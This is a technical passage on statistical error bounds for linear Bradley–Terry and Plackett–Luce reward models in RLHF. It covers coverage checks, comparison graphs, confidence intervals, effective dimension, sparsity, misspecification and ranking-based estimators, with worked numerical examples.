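Larger datasets can have much more extreme cases. Suppose a feature differs between the two responses only in comparisons about a rare topic, which make up one in 10,000, and the difference in those comparisons is 1. An error of 3 in the feature's weight gives a data norm of only 0.03. But on that topic, the fitted model could predict even odds when people choose one response 95% of the time.

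### What λ can and can't do

When Σ is singular, adding λI makes every length finite but adds no information. Let x₀ be the component of x orthogonal to all the compared difference vectors. The length of x is at least ‖x₀‖/√λ, and the right-hand side of the lemma is at least $C\sqrt\lambda B$. Their product is therefore at least $CB\|x_0\|$ for every λ and n.

For example, suppose we delete the 100 comparisons of a2 from the running example. With the λ that Zhu and colleagues suggest and C = 2√2, the error bound for a1 against a2 is then 5.05. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons of a1 with a0 lowers it only to 4.80. Both bounds are looser than the bound of 3.39 that follows from B alone.

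λ also has a cost in directions that the data cover. For a1 against a0, the same choice of λ gives a bound of 1.58 from 900 comparisons. No λ is necessary for this pair. The proof of the lemma also works with the pseudo-inverse of Σ, which inverts Σ within the span of the compared difference vectors, and with the rank of Σ in place of d. Whenever x lies in that span, we can use this version, and here it gives 0.30. Zhu and colleagues likewise allow λ = 0 if every permitted θ is orthogonal to the directions without data.

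A positive λ is more useful when some eigenvalues are tiny but not zero. It leaves directions with eigenvalues far above λ almost unchanged and treats directions with eigenvalues far below λ as if they had no data. λ appears only in the analysis, so changing it affects the guarantee but not $\hat\theta$. The analyst should fix λ before seeing the labels, because the probability in the lemma applies to a single fixed λ.

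Lengths should be for differences, not for single responses. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the first feature never varies. As λ goes to zero, the length of (1, 1) grows without limit, but the length of the difference (0, 1) never exceeds 1. (Their analysis of policies subtracts a reference vector for this reason.)

### The smallest eigenvalue

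Many papers state the error in Euclidean norm instead. The Euclidean error is at most the data-norm error divided by √α, where α is again the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The error in a reward difference is at most this bound times the Euclidean length of x. In the running example α = 0.1, so the Euclidean error is at most 1.01. The resulting bound on the error in the reward difference between a1 and a2 is 1.43, compared with 1.06 using the data norm. For a1 and a0, the pair with 900 comparisons, it is 1.01, compared with 0.34.

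The Euclidean bound treats every pair as if it lay in the worst-covered direction. It also depends on arbitrary units. If we recorded a2's feature as 0.1 instead of 1, its weight would be 5 instead of 0.5 and every reward would stay the same. But α would fall to 0.001, and the same data-norm error would allow a Euclidean error ten times as large. Inverse-covariance lengths with λ = 0 don't change under any invertible linear transformation of the features. (With λ > 0 they do, because λI treats all features as having the same units.)

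### Comparison graphs

Coverage is easiest to picture when each of d items has its own indicator feature. Σ is then the Laplacian of the comparison graph, which has an edge between each pair of items that annotators compared. Each diagonal entry of Σ is the share of comparisons that involve that item, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the share that involve that pair. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, so from here on α is the second smallest, which is positive exactly when the graph is connected.

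The squared length of a pair, divided by n, is the effective resistance R between the two items if each compared pair is replaced with an electrical resistor whose conductance is its number of comparisons. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) lists the rules for calculating R by hand: resistances add along a chain, and conductances add across parallel routes. The running example is a chain from a1 to a0 to a2, so R = 1/900 + 1/100 = 1/90, which corresponds to the 90 comparisons found earlier.

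Chen also proved that, with enough data, the MLE's error on a pair is close to √R, without the factor √d that Cauchy–Schwarz loses. It matches the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators, up to logarithms and a factor for how unequal the compared items are. The theorem has a further condition that is hard to check for an arbitrary graph. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, removed that condition. If the range of the scores is bounded and nα grows faster than (log d)², then with high probability every pair (j, k) satisfies

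$$\text{error}_{jk} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{R_{jk}\log d} \;+\; \frac{(\log d)^2}{n\alpha}.$$

The last term reflects a real source of error, as one of the paper's examples shows. Annotators compare each of two central items m times with each of the remaining items, but never compare the central items with each other. The central items have scores log 2 and −log 2, and the rest score 0. The estimated gap between the central items has a standard error of about $3/\sqrt{(d-2)m}$ and a bias of about 3/(4m). With 10,000 items and m = 100, the standard error is 0.003 and the bias is 0.0075. Adding items shrinks the standard error but not the bias, because each new item brings another poorly measured score.

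The data-norm rate is the same for every connected graph, but Shah and colleagues showed that the Euclidean rate depends on the graph. The eigenvalues of Σ always sum to 2, so α is at most 2/(d−1), and no graph can give a squared Euclidean error of lower order than d²/n. The complete graph, which compares every pair equally often, achieves this rate, as does the star, which compares one central item with each of the others. The rate is worse for the path, which compares each item only with its neighbours in a line, and for the barbell, which consists of two complete halves joined by a single pair. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, which used Thurstone's model, the graphs ranked in the same order.

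Suppose 100 items have equal rewards and each graph has 99,000 comparisons, spread evenly over its compared pairs. The large-sample errors, in log odds, are as follows.

| Graph | Data-norm error | Root-mean-square error over all pairs | Standard error, worst pair | Squared Euclidean rate (Shah and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 | d²/n |
| Star | 0.063 | 0.089 | 0.089 | d²/n |
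| Barbell | 0.063 | 0.24 | 0.33 | between d³/n and d⁴/n |
| Path | 0.063 | 0.37 | 0.63 | between d³/n and d⁴/n |

The barbell resembles a preference dataset with two styles of answer, where annotators often compare answers within a style but rarely across styles. The bridging pair receives only about 40 comparisons, and every estimate of how items in one half compare with items in the other depends on them.

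The gap between d³ and d⁴ comes from the smallest eigenvalue. For the path, a bound based on α allows a standard error of up to 2.8 for every pair, but the true standard error is 0.63 for the two ends and 0.063 for neighbours. *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, the journal version of the work by Shah and colleagues, conjectures that the correct squared rate is the trace of Σ's pseudo-inverse, divided by n. For the path, this is of order d³/n.

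Later work on the Bradley–Terry model supports this. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) bounds the relative error in the strengths using resistances. For a fixed number of comparisons per edge, its bound for the path grows as √d, while an earlier bound based on a spectral gap grows as d². *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2020) shows that the trace of a weighted Laplacian's pseudo-inverse gives the best possible rate, up to a constant. This result measures error by the angle between the estimated and true strength vectors and assumes many comparisons per edge.

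Estimates for uncompared pairs rely heavily on the Bradley–Terry model. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a weaker assumption, strong stochastic transitivity, in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*. Roughly, this assumption means that an item's chance of winning can't fall when its opponent is replaced by a lower-ranked one. They found that for many connected graphs, even unlimited data on the compared pairs doesn't determine the other probabilities under this assumption. In the running example, a1 beats a0 73% of the time and a2 beats a0 62% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity implies only that a1 beats a2 between 50% and 73% of the time, while the Bradley–Terry formula gives 62%.

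In RLHF, most responses are compared with only one other response, so estimating the difference in reward between responses from different pairs also depends on the reward being linear in the shared features.

### Sample and population covariance

So far Σ has been the sample covariance, calculated from the pairs in the dataset, and the lemma requires only this. If developers draw pairs at random from a fixed source, there is also a population covariance, $\bar\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$. It helps in planning a dataset, and it gives the mean squared error on new pairs from the same source, $v^\top\bar\Sigma v$.

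The number of comparisons that brings the two matrices close depends on how unusual the rarest pairs are. Suppose that no squared length, measured with $\bar\Sigma^{-1}$, exceeds K. The matrix Chernoff bound, a standard result on sums of random matrices, shows that

$$n \ge 8K\log(d/\delta)$$

comparisons are enough for Σ to be at least half of $\bar\Sigma$ in every direction, with probability at least 1−δ. The root-mean-square error on new pairs is then at most √2 times the data norm.

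K can't be less than d, since the squared lengths average d. With d = 4,096, δ = 0.05 and K = d, the formula gives about 370,000 comparisons. If the difference vectors are roughly Gaussian, about 12 comparisons per feature, or 49,000 in total, are enough. A feature that varies in only one comparison in 10,000 by itself makes K at least 10,000. With fewer comparisons than features, Σ is singular even if $\bar\Sigma$ isn't. A small data norm then doesn't guarantee a small error on new pairs that differ in directions the sample missed.

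The logarithm is unavoidable when each item has its own feature, because it takes about (d/2) log d random comparisons before every item has appeared. For graphs with uneven sampling, Han, Luo and Xu show that if each pair enters the dataset independently with probability at least p, and dp grows faster than (log d)², then nα is at least a constant times dp, no matter how much more often some pairs appear than others.

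### Checks to run

Anyone with the feature vectors can check coverage before paying for labels. A sensible first step is to compute the eigenvalues of Σ. For each eigenvalue at or near zero, with eigenvector u, one can then calculate ⟨u, x⟩ for pairs of responses that the policy might produce. If these products are all zero, the lack of data along u doesn't affect how the reward model ranks those responses. Otherwise, the reward model will have to rank some of them using a weight that the data don't determine.

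The next step is to calculate the lengths of the differences that matter, such as those between a candidate policy's responses and the starting model's. This takes one factorization of Σ + λI and then one linear solve per pair. With λ = 0, the large-sample standard error is at least twice the length divided by √n, because the logistic slope is at most 1/4. With 100,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, the standard error is at least 0.40 for a pair of ordinary length 64. It is at least 1.9 for a pair of length 300, because the whole dataset provides only about as much information on that pair as one direct comparison would. Such pairs are natural candidates for further labels.

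It's best to judge these lengths against those of held-out comparisons, since each pair in the dataset contributes to Σ and so looks slightly better covered than it is. Developers should also repeat the check as training moves the policy, because a response can be far from the data even in a well-covered direction. In the running example, a response with features (10, 0) differs from a0 by a vector of length 10.5, so its reward error is ten times that of a1, assuming the reward is still linear that far out. The check also can't detect a difference that the feature map leaves out. If φ doesn't distinguish a true statement from a false one, their difference vector has length zero, which looks like perfect coverage.

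## Turning the bound into a number for a real dataset

Take a dataset of 50,000 comparisons and a linear reward on LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features. Suppose that reward differences on the compared pairs never exceed 4 in either direction, so every choice probability lies between 1.8% and 98.2%. The curvature constant is then γ = σ'(4) = 0.0177. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 0, the explicit form of the lemma gives

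$$\frac{1}{2\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{4096 + 221.5 + 6.0}{50{,}000}} \approx 28.3 \times 0.294 \approx 8.3.$$

The true and estimated differences both lie within ±4, so the error on a pair can't exceed 8. With 50,000 labels, the bound is still above 8, which makes it weaker than what the analyst knew before buying any. It drops below 8 at about 54,000 comparisons, and reducing it to 0.5 would take about 14 million. With the constants of Chen and colleagues, the bound at 50,000 labels is 16.7. The bound is also very sensitive to the assumed range. At 50,000 labels, it is 1.4 for a range of ±2 and 60 for a range of ±6.

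Most of the looseness comes from γ, since the proof combines the largest possible label noise with the smallest possible curvature. Suppose instead that the difference vectors are roughly Gaussian and the true reward differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, which puts 99% of them within ±4. The average slope is then 0.177, ten times γ, and the large-sample error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4096}{0.177 \times 50{,}000}} \approx 0.68.$$

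The bound is 12 times this, so it overstates the number of comparisons needed by a factor of about 150. Reaching an error of 0.5 would take roughly 93,000 comparisons.

The remaining difficulty is the number of features, d. Even if all the reward differences were close to zero, where labels are most informative, the error bound would be 0.57. A better treatment of γ can't reduce this, so some of the alternatives below replace d instead.

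### The Fisher information at the fit

The simplest alternative replaces the worst-case slope with the slopes at the fitted parameter:

$$\hat H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(\langle\hat\theta,x_i\rangle)\,x_ix_i^\top, \qquad \langle\hat\theta,x\rangle \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{x^\top\hat H^{-1}x}{n}}.$$

The second expression is the plug-in (or Wald) 95% interval for the reward difference of a pair with difference vector x. For a1 against a2 in the running example, it is ±0.43, compared with ±1.06 from the lemma. For a pair of ordinary length in the language-model example, it is about ±1.3.

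For a pair chosen before the analyst sees the labels, the interval's coverage approaches 95% as n grows with d fixed. To cover all pairs at once, as reinforcement learning requires, the analyst must replace 1.96 with the square root of the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is about 65 for 4,096 features.

What the plug-in interval gives up is a guarantee at any particular n. Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, prove a finite-sample version for a single pair. It replaces 1.96 with $5.2\sqrt{\log(2(2+m)/\delta)}$, where m is the number of distinct difference vectors. The theorem requires that no comparison has too much influence on the fit. With H now the Fisher information at θ*, every i must satisfy

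$$\frac{x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i}{n} \le \frac{1}{d+\log(6(2+m)/\delta)}.$$

The left side is at least 4d/n for some comparison, so the condition can hold only if n is at least about 4d², or 67 million when d = 4,096. The running example easily meets the condition, but the resulting interval for a1 against a2 is ±2.6, which is wider than the lemma's.

*Confidence Sets under Generalized Self-Concordance* (Liu and Harchaoui, 2023) proves a similar result for the whole plug-in ellipsoid but leaves a constant in the radius unspecified. Its sample-size condition contains the ratio $R^2 d/\mu_{\min}$, where $R$ is the length of the longest difference vector and $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. Since the trace of $H$ is at most $R^2/4$, this ratio is also at least $4d^2$.

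Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, show that Gaussian difference vectors don't require order d² comparisons. A constant times S(d + log(1/δ)) is enough, where S is the larger of e and the standard deviation of the true reward differences. The excess loss, meaning the expected log loss on a new comparison minus that of θ*, is then at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n. Neither bound contains γ or an exponential of the reward scale. However, the constants are unspecified, and they note that exponential dependence on the scale is unavoidable if the features are only assumed to have light tails. So γ comes partly from the method of proof and partly from allowing less well-behaved feature distributions.

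The excess loss is also useful for judging a dataset. Under the classical approximation, it averages d/(2n), which is 0.041 here. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the true reward lowers the log loss by about 0.17 compared with guessing, so estimation error removes roughly a quarter of the possible improvement.

All of this assumes that a finite MLE exists. Chardon and colleagues review a classical result that, when difference vectors have a continuous distribution, a finite MLE is unlikely until n passes about 2d, or 8,192 comparisons here. Strong preferences raise this threshold. Near the threshold, the fitted model exaggerates reward differences and predicts probabilities too close to 0 or 1, which makes the slopes in $\hat H$ too small and the classical formula unreliable.

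### Effective dimension in place of d

When Σ has many small eigenvalues, counting every feature equally is wasteful. The ridge effective dimension counts a direction with eigenvalue $\mu_j$ as $\mu_j/(\mu_j+\lambda)$ of a feature:

$$d_\lambda = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\big) = \sum_{j=1}^d \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda}.$$

It never exceeds the rank of Σ, and it falls as λ rises. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses it in place of d in a bound for language models that learn from their own judgements. In the proof of the lemma it appears as soon as one keeps the trace of M instead of bounding it by d/n. The result is

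$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le \frac{1}{2\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d_\lambda+2\sqrt{d_\lambda\log(1/\delta)}+2\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + 2B\sqrt{\lambda}.$$

This is a finite-sample guarantee under the lemma's original assumptions. Suppose, for example, that every difference vector has length 1, B = 4 and the eigenvalues fall off as 1/j², a spectrum invented for illustration. With λ = 0.002, the effective dimension is about 27 and the bound is 0.90 + 0.36 = 1.26, compared with 8.3 before. Anyone with the feature vectors can compute the dataset's actual spectrum.

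The drawback is the term with B. If the reward depends on a feature that rarely varies, that feature needs a large weight, so θ* has a large norm and B must be large. Using the effective dimension therefore helps when the reward depends mainly on directions that the data cover well. The bound still contains γ.

An analyst can address both problems by actually adding a penalty $(\lambda/2)\|\theta\|^2$ to the average loss, which, unlike the λ in the lemma, changes the estimate. For a correct model, *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (2009) describes the fit's error using a variance term and a bias term. With H again the Fisher information, the squared error in the norm of H is roughly

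$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\big(H^2(H+\lambda I)^{-2}\big)}{n} + \lambda^2\,\theta^{*\top}H(H+\lambda I)^{-2}\theta^*.$$

*Beyond Least-Squares* (2019) shows that the excess loss of such a fit can fall as fast as 1/n if the eigenvalues decay quickly and θ* is concentrated in the well-covered directions. The variance term is easy to estimate, but the bias term depends on the unknown θ*. Plug-in intervals around a penalized fit leave out the bias, so they can be too narrow.

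### Sparse rewards

If only k of the d weights are nonzero, fewer comparisons should be enough. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) proves that the best possible squared error in the data norm is then of order k log(d/k)/n. For k = 200 and d = 4,096, k log(d/k) is about 604, which would cut the squared error about sevenfold.

The estimator that achieves this rate maximizes the likelihood over all parameters with at most k nonzero weights. In the notation used here, their guarantee is

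$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma^2 \le \frac{96\,\omega^2}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{k\log(d/k)+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where ω is σ(4) = 0.98 for a range of ±4. In the language-model example this bounds the error by 60, which is worse than the 8.3 for a dense parameter. The rate is better, but the constant is about 370 times larger. With the dense bound's constant, the result would be 3.1.

Searching every set of k features is also infeasible, so in practice people add a penalty β‖θ‖₁, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Yao and colleagues prove two rates for this estimator, both with β proportional to 1/√n:

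- Without any condition on Σ, the squared error is of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. This shrinks more slowly in n, although it contains 1/γ only once.
- With a restricted eigenvalue condition, the squared error is of order k log d/n. The condition says that for any parameter error concentrated on at most k features, the squared data norm is at least half the squared Euclidean length.

The second result is harder to use than it looks. Its condition requires each feature to have a mean square of at least 1/2, so some difference vector must have length at least √(d/2), or 45 with 4,096 features. Yao and colleagues treat the limits on feature length and parameter length as constants, but their γ covers every reward difference those limits allow. To keep these differences within ±4, the limit on parameter length, B, can be at most 0.09. Constraining the fitted reward differences directly would avoid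 the problem.

In experiments on frozen Llama-3.2-1B features (d = 2,048), the penalty improved test accuracy by at least 3%. On one dataset it kept 4.5% of the weights with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200. Both sample sizes are below 2d, where the unpenalized fit almost certainly has no finite solution, so the baseline depended on when training stopped. The results show that some regularization helps, but not that human preferences are sparse in these features, since the number of selected weights was still rising with n. Sparsity also depends on the coordinates, because rotating the features leaves the set of possible reward functions unchanged but generally makes a sparse θ dense.

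### The bootstrap and simulation

To estimate the uncertainty in a reward difference with the bootstrap, an analyst draws n comparisons from the dataset with replacement, refits the reward, and repeats this several hundred times. The spread of the difference across the refits gives an interval without a variance formula. If the labels aren't independent, the analyst should resample whole groups, such as all the comparisons from one annotator.

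Like the plug-in interval, the bootstrap is justified when n is large compared with d, and it has no finite-sample guarantee. It also needs more data than the original fit, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct comparisons, or 31,600 of 50,000. With 10,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, a resample has about 6,300 distinct comparisons, so the refit almost certainly has no finite MLE. Adding a penalty makes the refits possible but biases the intervals.

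Simulation is often the most informative check. The analyst keeps the real difference vectors, picks a parameter to serve as θ*, draws labels from the Bradley–Terry model and fits the reward. Because θ* is known, the analyst can measure the error in the data norm, the error on a particular pair, or how often the fitted reward ranks the wrong response higher. The largest error in 59 simulated datasets is above the true 95th percentile with 95% probability, and this guarantee has no unknown constants.

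That guarantee covers only the chosen θ*, and only if the choice model is correct. The fitted parameter is a natural choice for θ*, but its norm tends to be too large when d/n isn't small. It's better to try several norms, including one that gives well-calibrated probabilities on held-out comparisons, and several directions, including some the data cover poorly.

### When choices don't follow the model

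All these methods except the ordinary bootstrap assume so far that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain what the fit estimates when it isn't. If p(x) is the actual probability that people choose the first response in a pair, the fit converges to

$$\bar\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)\big)\Big],$$

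where the average runs over pairs in proportion to how often annotators compare them. The limit is the closest Bradley–Terry model to the real choice rates, and which model is closest depends on the comparisons.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example that no reward can fit, however good the features. People choose y1 over y2, y2 over y3, and y3 over y1, each two-thirds of the time. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards converge to the same value. But if 80% of the comparisons are between y1 and y2 and 10% are on each of the other two pairs, y1's reward ends up 0.28 above y3's and 0.56 above y2's. If the 80% are between y2 and y3 instead, y2 ranks first. More labels make the estimate of each ranking more precise, but the ranking still depends on how often each pair is compared. Pooling annotators who have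 different rewards can also violate the Bradley–Terry model.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the convergence on synthetic data with 16 items and a small neural-network reward. They built choice rates that violate the Bradley–Terry model but have the same closest Bradley–Terry reward as a set of rates that satisfy it. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the root-mean-square error relative to that reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in choice probabilities fell only from 10 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 6.9 to 2.8 when the model was correct. Even when the model was correct, the reward error fell only from 0.24 to 0.10, much less than the 32-fold drop that a 1/√n rate would predict.

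Misspecification also invalidates the plug-in variance, which relies on a label's variance being equal to the slope of the logistic function. Suppose the fit predicts 95% for a group of pairs on which people actually choose the favoured response 80% of the time. The model's variance for such a label is 0.048, but the mean squared residual is 0.18. The sandwich variance uses the observed residuals instead:

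$$\frac{1}{n}\hat H^{-1}\hat G\hat H^{-1}, \qquad \hat G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\sigma(\langle\hat\theta,x_i\rangle)\big)^2x_ix_i^\top.$$

If the model is correct, Ĝ and Ĥ have the same limit and the formula reduces to the plug-in variance. If it isn't, the sandwich formula still gives valid large-sample intervals for the reward differences under $\bar\theta$ when the pairs are treated as a random sample. Bootstrapping the comparisons estimates the same variance. Neither method measures how far $\bar\theta$ is from a reward worth optimizing.

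When the model is misspecified, Liu and Harchaoui's bounds have the trace of H⁻¹G in place of d, where G is the limit of Ĝ. They also call this trace an effective dimension, but it measures misspecification and equals d for a correct model, whatever the eigenvalues of Σ. For Gaussian and similarly regular features, Chardon and colleagues find that misspecification worsens only the confidence term. Up to logarithms of S, the excess loss relative to $\bar\theta$ is of order (d + S log(1/δ))/n.

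### Measurements on real features

Pukdee and colleagues also fitted linear rewards to frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct features, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. They tested the rewards from all four datasets on UltraFeedback comparisons relabelled by a separate reward model. For a linear reward, their connectivity measure is the mean squared reward difference on the training pairs divided by the reward's variation on the test distribution, taken in the direction where this ratio is smallest.

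| Training data | Connectivity | Reward margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.00033 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.00009 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 0.0015 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.0009 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

Even when training and test comparisons both came from UltraFeedback, an error in the worst direction could be roughly 33 times as large on the test distribution as on the training pairs. For PKU-SafeRLHF the factor is over 100. Accuracy was much better than these factors might suggest because they describe the worst direction, and the true reward need not depend on it. The margins look overconfident, since a margin of 11, read as log odds, means a choice probability above 99.99%, which is hard to reconcile with 82% accuracy. The theory predicts this overconfidence when there are only 2.4 comparisons per feature, as there are here.

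Indirect evidence also suggests that a few directions matter most. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computed the principal directions of the difference vectors in 550,000 comparisons. With features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model, the first direction scored 86.9% on the RewardBench test, against 86.2% for a trained linear reward. Most of the best-performing directions among the top 100 were in the first 40. This makes a small effective dimension plausible, but we can't infer a direction's eigenvalue from its accuracy. The features also came from a model already trained to predict preferences, which would tend to make preference the main source of variation.

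If developers train the feature map along with the reward, as Liu and colleagues say is typical for language models, the difference vectors depend on the labels and the theorem no longer applies. Developers can avoid this by training the feature map on some of the comparisons, freezing it, and fitting the final linear layer to the rest. The results for linear rewards then apply to this final fit, with $\bar\theta$ in place of θ* if the learned features can't represent the true reward exactly.

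## Rankings of K responses: one likelihood or many pairs

An annotator can rank several responses to a prompt instead of choosing between two. OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT and turned each one into pairs, as Zhu and colleagues describe. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise outcomes, so four responses give six outcomes and nine give 36. The outcomes from one ranking aren't independent, so the pairwise error bound doesn't apply to them directly. Developers can either fit a model of the whole ranking or fit the Bradley–Terry model to the pairs and account for the dependence.

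### The Plackett–Luce model

In the Plackett–Luce model, the annotator picks the best of the K responses, then the best of the remaining K−1, and so on. At each stage, a response's chance of being picked is its share of the combined strength of the responses that remain. If σ(j) is the response in place j, a ranking has probability

$$P(\sigma \mid s) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(s,a_{\sigma(j)})}}{\sum_{k=j}^{K} e^{r(s,a_{\sigma(k)})}}.$$

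With K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model.

In the running example, the rewards of a0, a1 and a2 are 0, 1 and 0.5. The annotator puts a1 first with probability 51%, and then prefers a2 to a0 with probability 62%, so the ranking a1, a2, a0 has probability 31.5%. The other two rankings that place a1 above a0 have probabilities 19.1% and 22.5%. These three probabilities add up to 73.1%, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that a1 beats a0.

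Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, describe an equivalent way to generate Plackett–Luce choices: each item's score is its reward plus independent standard Gumbel noise, and the highest score wins. Sorting by these scores gives a Plackett–Luce ranking. The difference between two independent standard Gumbel variables follows the standard logistic distribution, so any two responses follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, whatever else is in the set. Economists call the underlying property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

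### Why both fits recover θ*

The first option is to maximize the Plackett–Luce likelihood, which I'll call the full likelihood. The second is pair splitting, which maximizes

$$\ell_{\text{split}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n \sum_{j<k} \log \sigma\big(\langle \theta,\; \phi(s_i,a_{\sigma_i(j)}) - \phi(s_i,a_{\sigma_i(k)})\rangle\big),$$

where n is now the number of rankings. Both functions are concave in θ.

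The full likelihood recovers θ* because the expected log-likelihood of a correct model is highest at the true parameter. Pair splitting multiplies the pairwise probabilities as if they were independent, which gives the wrong joint distribution, but the expectation of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are correlated. As with separate comparisons, each pair's expected loss depends on θ only through a Kullback–Leibler divergence that is zero at θ*. Zhu and colleagues conclude that θ* minimizes every term at once and, under the full-rank condition, is the only minimizer of their sum. The dependence within a ranking therefore affects the variance of the estimate but not its limit.

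This argument depends on using all the pairs. If a developer keeps only the best and worst response from each ranking, the fit in the running example converges to rewards of 1.5 for a1 and 0.66 for a2, when the true values are 1 and 0.5. The reward for a1 is too high because a1 is first and a0 last in 31.5% of rankings, and the reverse happens in 7.0%, which gives log odds of 1.5 instead of 1. Keeping only pairs of adjacent responses has the opposite effect, lowering the log odds of a1 against a0 to 0.74. Keeping only the pairs that include the winner is safe, because when one of two given responses comes first, the odds between them are still the Bradley–Terry odds.

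### The finite-sample bounds

Let Σ be the average of $xx^\top$ over all pairs in all n rankings. Theorem 4.1 of Zhu and colleagues concerns the full likelihood. With probability at least 1−δ,

$$\|\hat\theta_{\text{full}} - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}, \qquad \gamma = e^{-4LB}.$$

Their Theorem 4.2 gives pair splitting the same bound as the full likelihood, but without the K⁴ and with the larger γ from the pairwise bound. For LB = 1, K = 4 and λ = 0, the bound for the full likelihood is about 92 times the bound for splitting, ignoring the unspecified constants.

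Theorem 4.3 points the other way. As n grows, both estimates become normally distributed around θ*, and the full likelihood has the smaller variance. It is the maximum-likelihood estimate of a correct model, so its asymptotic variance is the inverse of the Fisher information, which no regular estimator can beat. Splitting has a sandwich variance that is at least as large in every direction. (The information matrix printed in the theorem counts every pair of responses twice and needs a factor of 1/2, which the second-derivative matrix in the paper's appendix includes. Without it, the theorem would give the two estimators different variances even at K = 2, where they are identical.)

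The theorems don't conflict, because an upper bound only limits how large an error can be. A better estimator can have a larger bound if that bound is loose. Zhu and colleagues attribute the K⁴ to their analysis, which they say is probably loose.

### Repairing the proofs

The published proofs of Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 contain a gap, although the results survive. Write N = K(K−1)/2 for the number of pairs per ranking. Let X have all nN difference vectors as its rows, and let V contain the residuals that multiply them in the gradient at θ*. For λ = 0, the squared gradient norm is

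$$\|\nabla f(\theta^*)\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \frac{N}{n}\, V^\top P V,$$

where f is the average loss per ranking and P is the projection onto the d-dimensional column space of X. The pairwise proof gets its factor d from the trace of this projection. For rankings, Zhu and colleagues replace P with the identity, which is a valid upper bound, and are left with ‖V‖². They then bound ‖V‖² by a multiple of d + log(1/δ), but it has nN terms and grows with n. With equal rewards, every residual in pair splitting is ±1/2, so 1,000 rankings of four responses give ‖V‖² = 1,500 whatever d is. A bound based on this number would never shrink.

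Keeping P fixes the problem. The tail inequality of Hsu and colleagues allows dependent entries, provided V is sub-Gaussian as a vector. For t = log(1/δ), it gives

$$V^\top P V \le s^2\big(d + 2\sqrt{dt} + 2t\big)$$

with probability at least 1−δ. Different rankings are independent, so s only has to cover the residuals of one ranking. In pair splitting, each of the N residuals lies in an interval of length 1, and Hoeffding's lemma gives s = √N/2. The curvature of f is at least γN times Σ. When we divide the gradient norm by γN, every factor of K cancels. What remains is the explicit pairwise bound, with n counting rankings instead of comparisons, and it proves Theorem 4.2 for λ = 0. A positive λ adds the same terms as before.

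This bound treats a ranking of nine responses as no better than a single comparison, which is too pessimistic. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that a Plackett–Luce ranking contains ⌊K/2⌋ independent comparisons, because pairs with no response in common depend on separate Gumbel noise. We can use this in the proof. For even K, the pairs divide into K−1 groups of K/2 disjoint pairs, like the rounds of a tournament. Residuals within a group are independent, and adding up the groups gives s = √(K−1)/2. (For odd K there are K groups and s = √K/2.) The bound becomes

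$$\|\hat\theta_{\text{split}}-\theta^*\|_\Sigma \le \frac{1}{2\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+2\sqrt{dt}+2t}{n\lfloor K/2\rfloor}},$$

so a ranking of four now counts as two comparisons and a ranking of nine as four.

For the full likelihood, the residual of a pair is the probability that the annotator would have picked the lower-ranked response at the stage when they picked the higher-ranked one. The absolute residuals in one ranking add up to at most K−1, so s = K is enough. Combined with the factor N, this gives the K⁴ in Theorem 4.1. The squared residuals also add up to at most K−1, which allows s = √(K−1) and reduces K⁴ to K³ for the same estimator.

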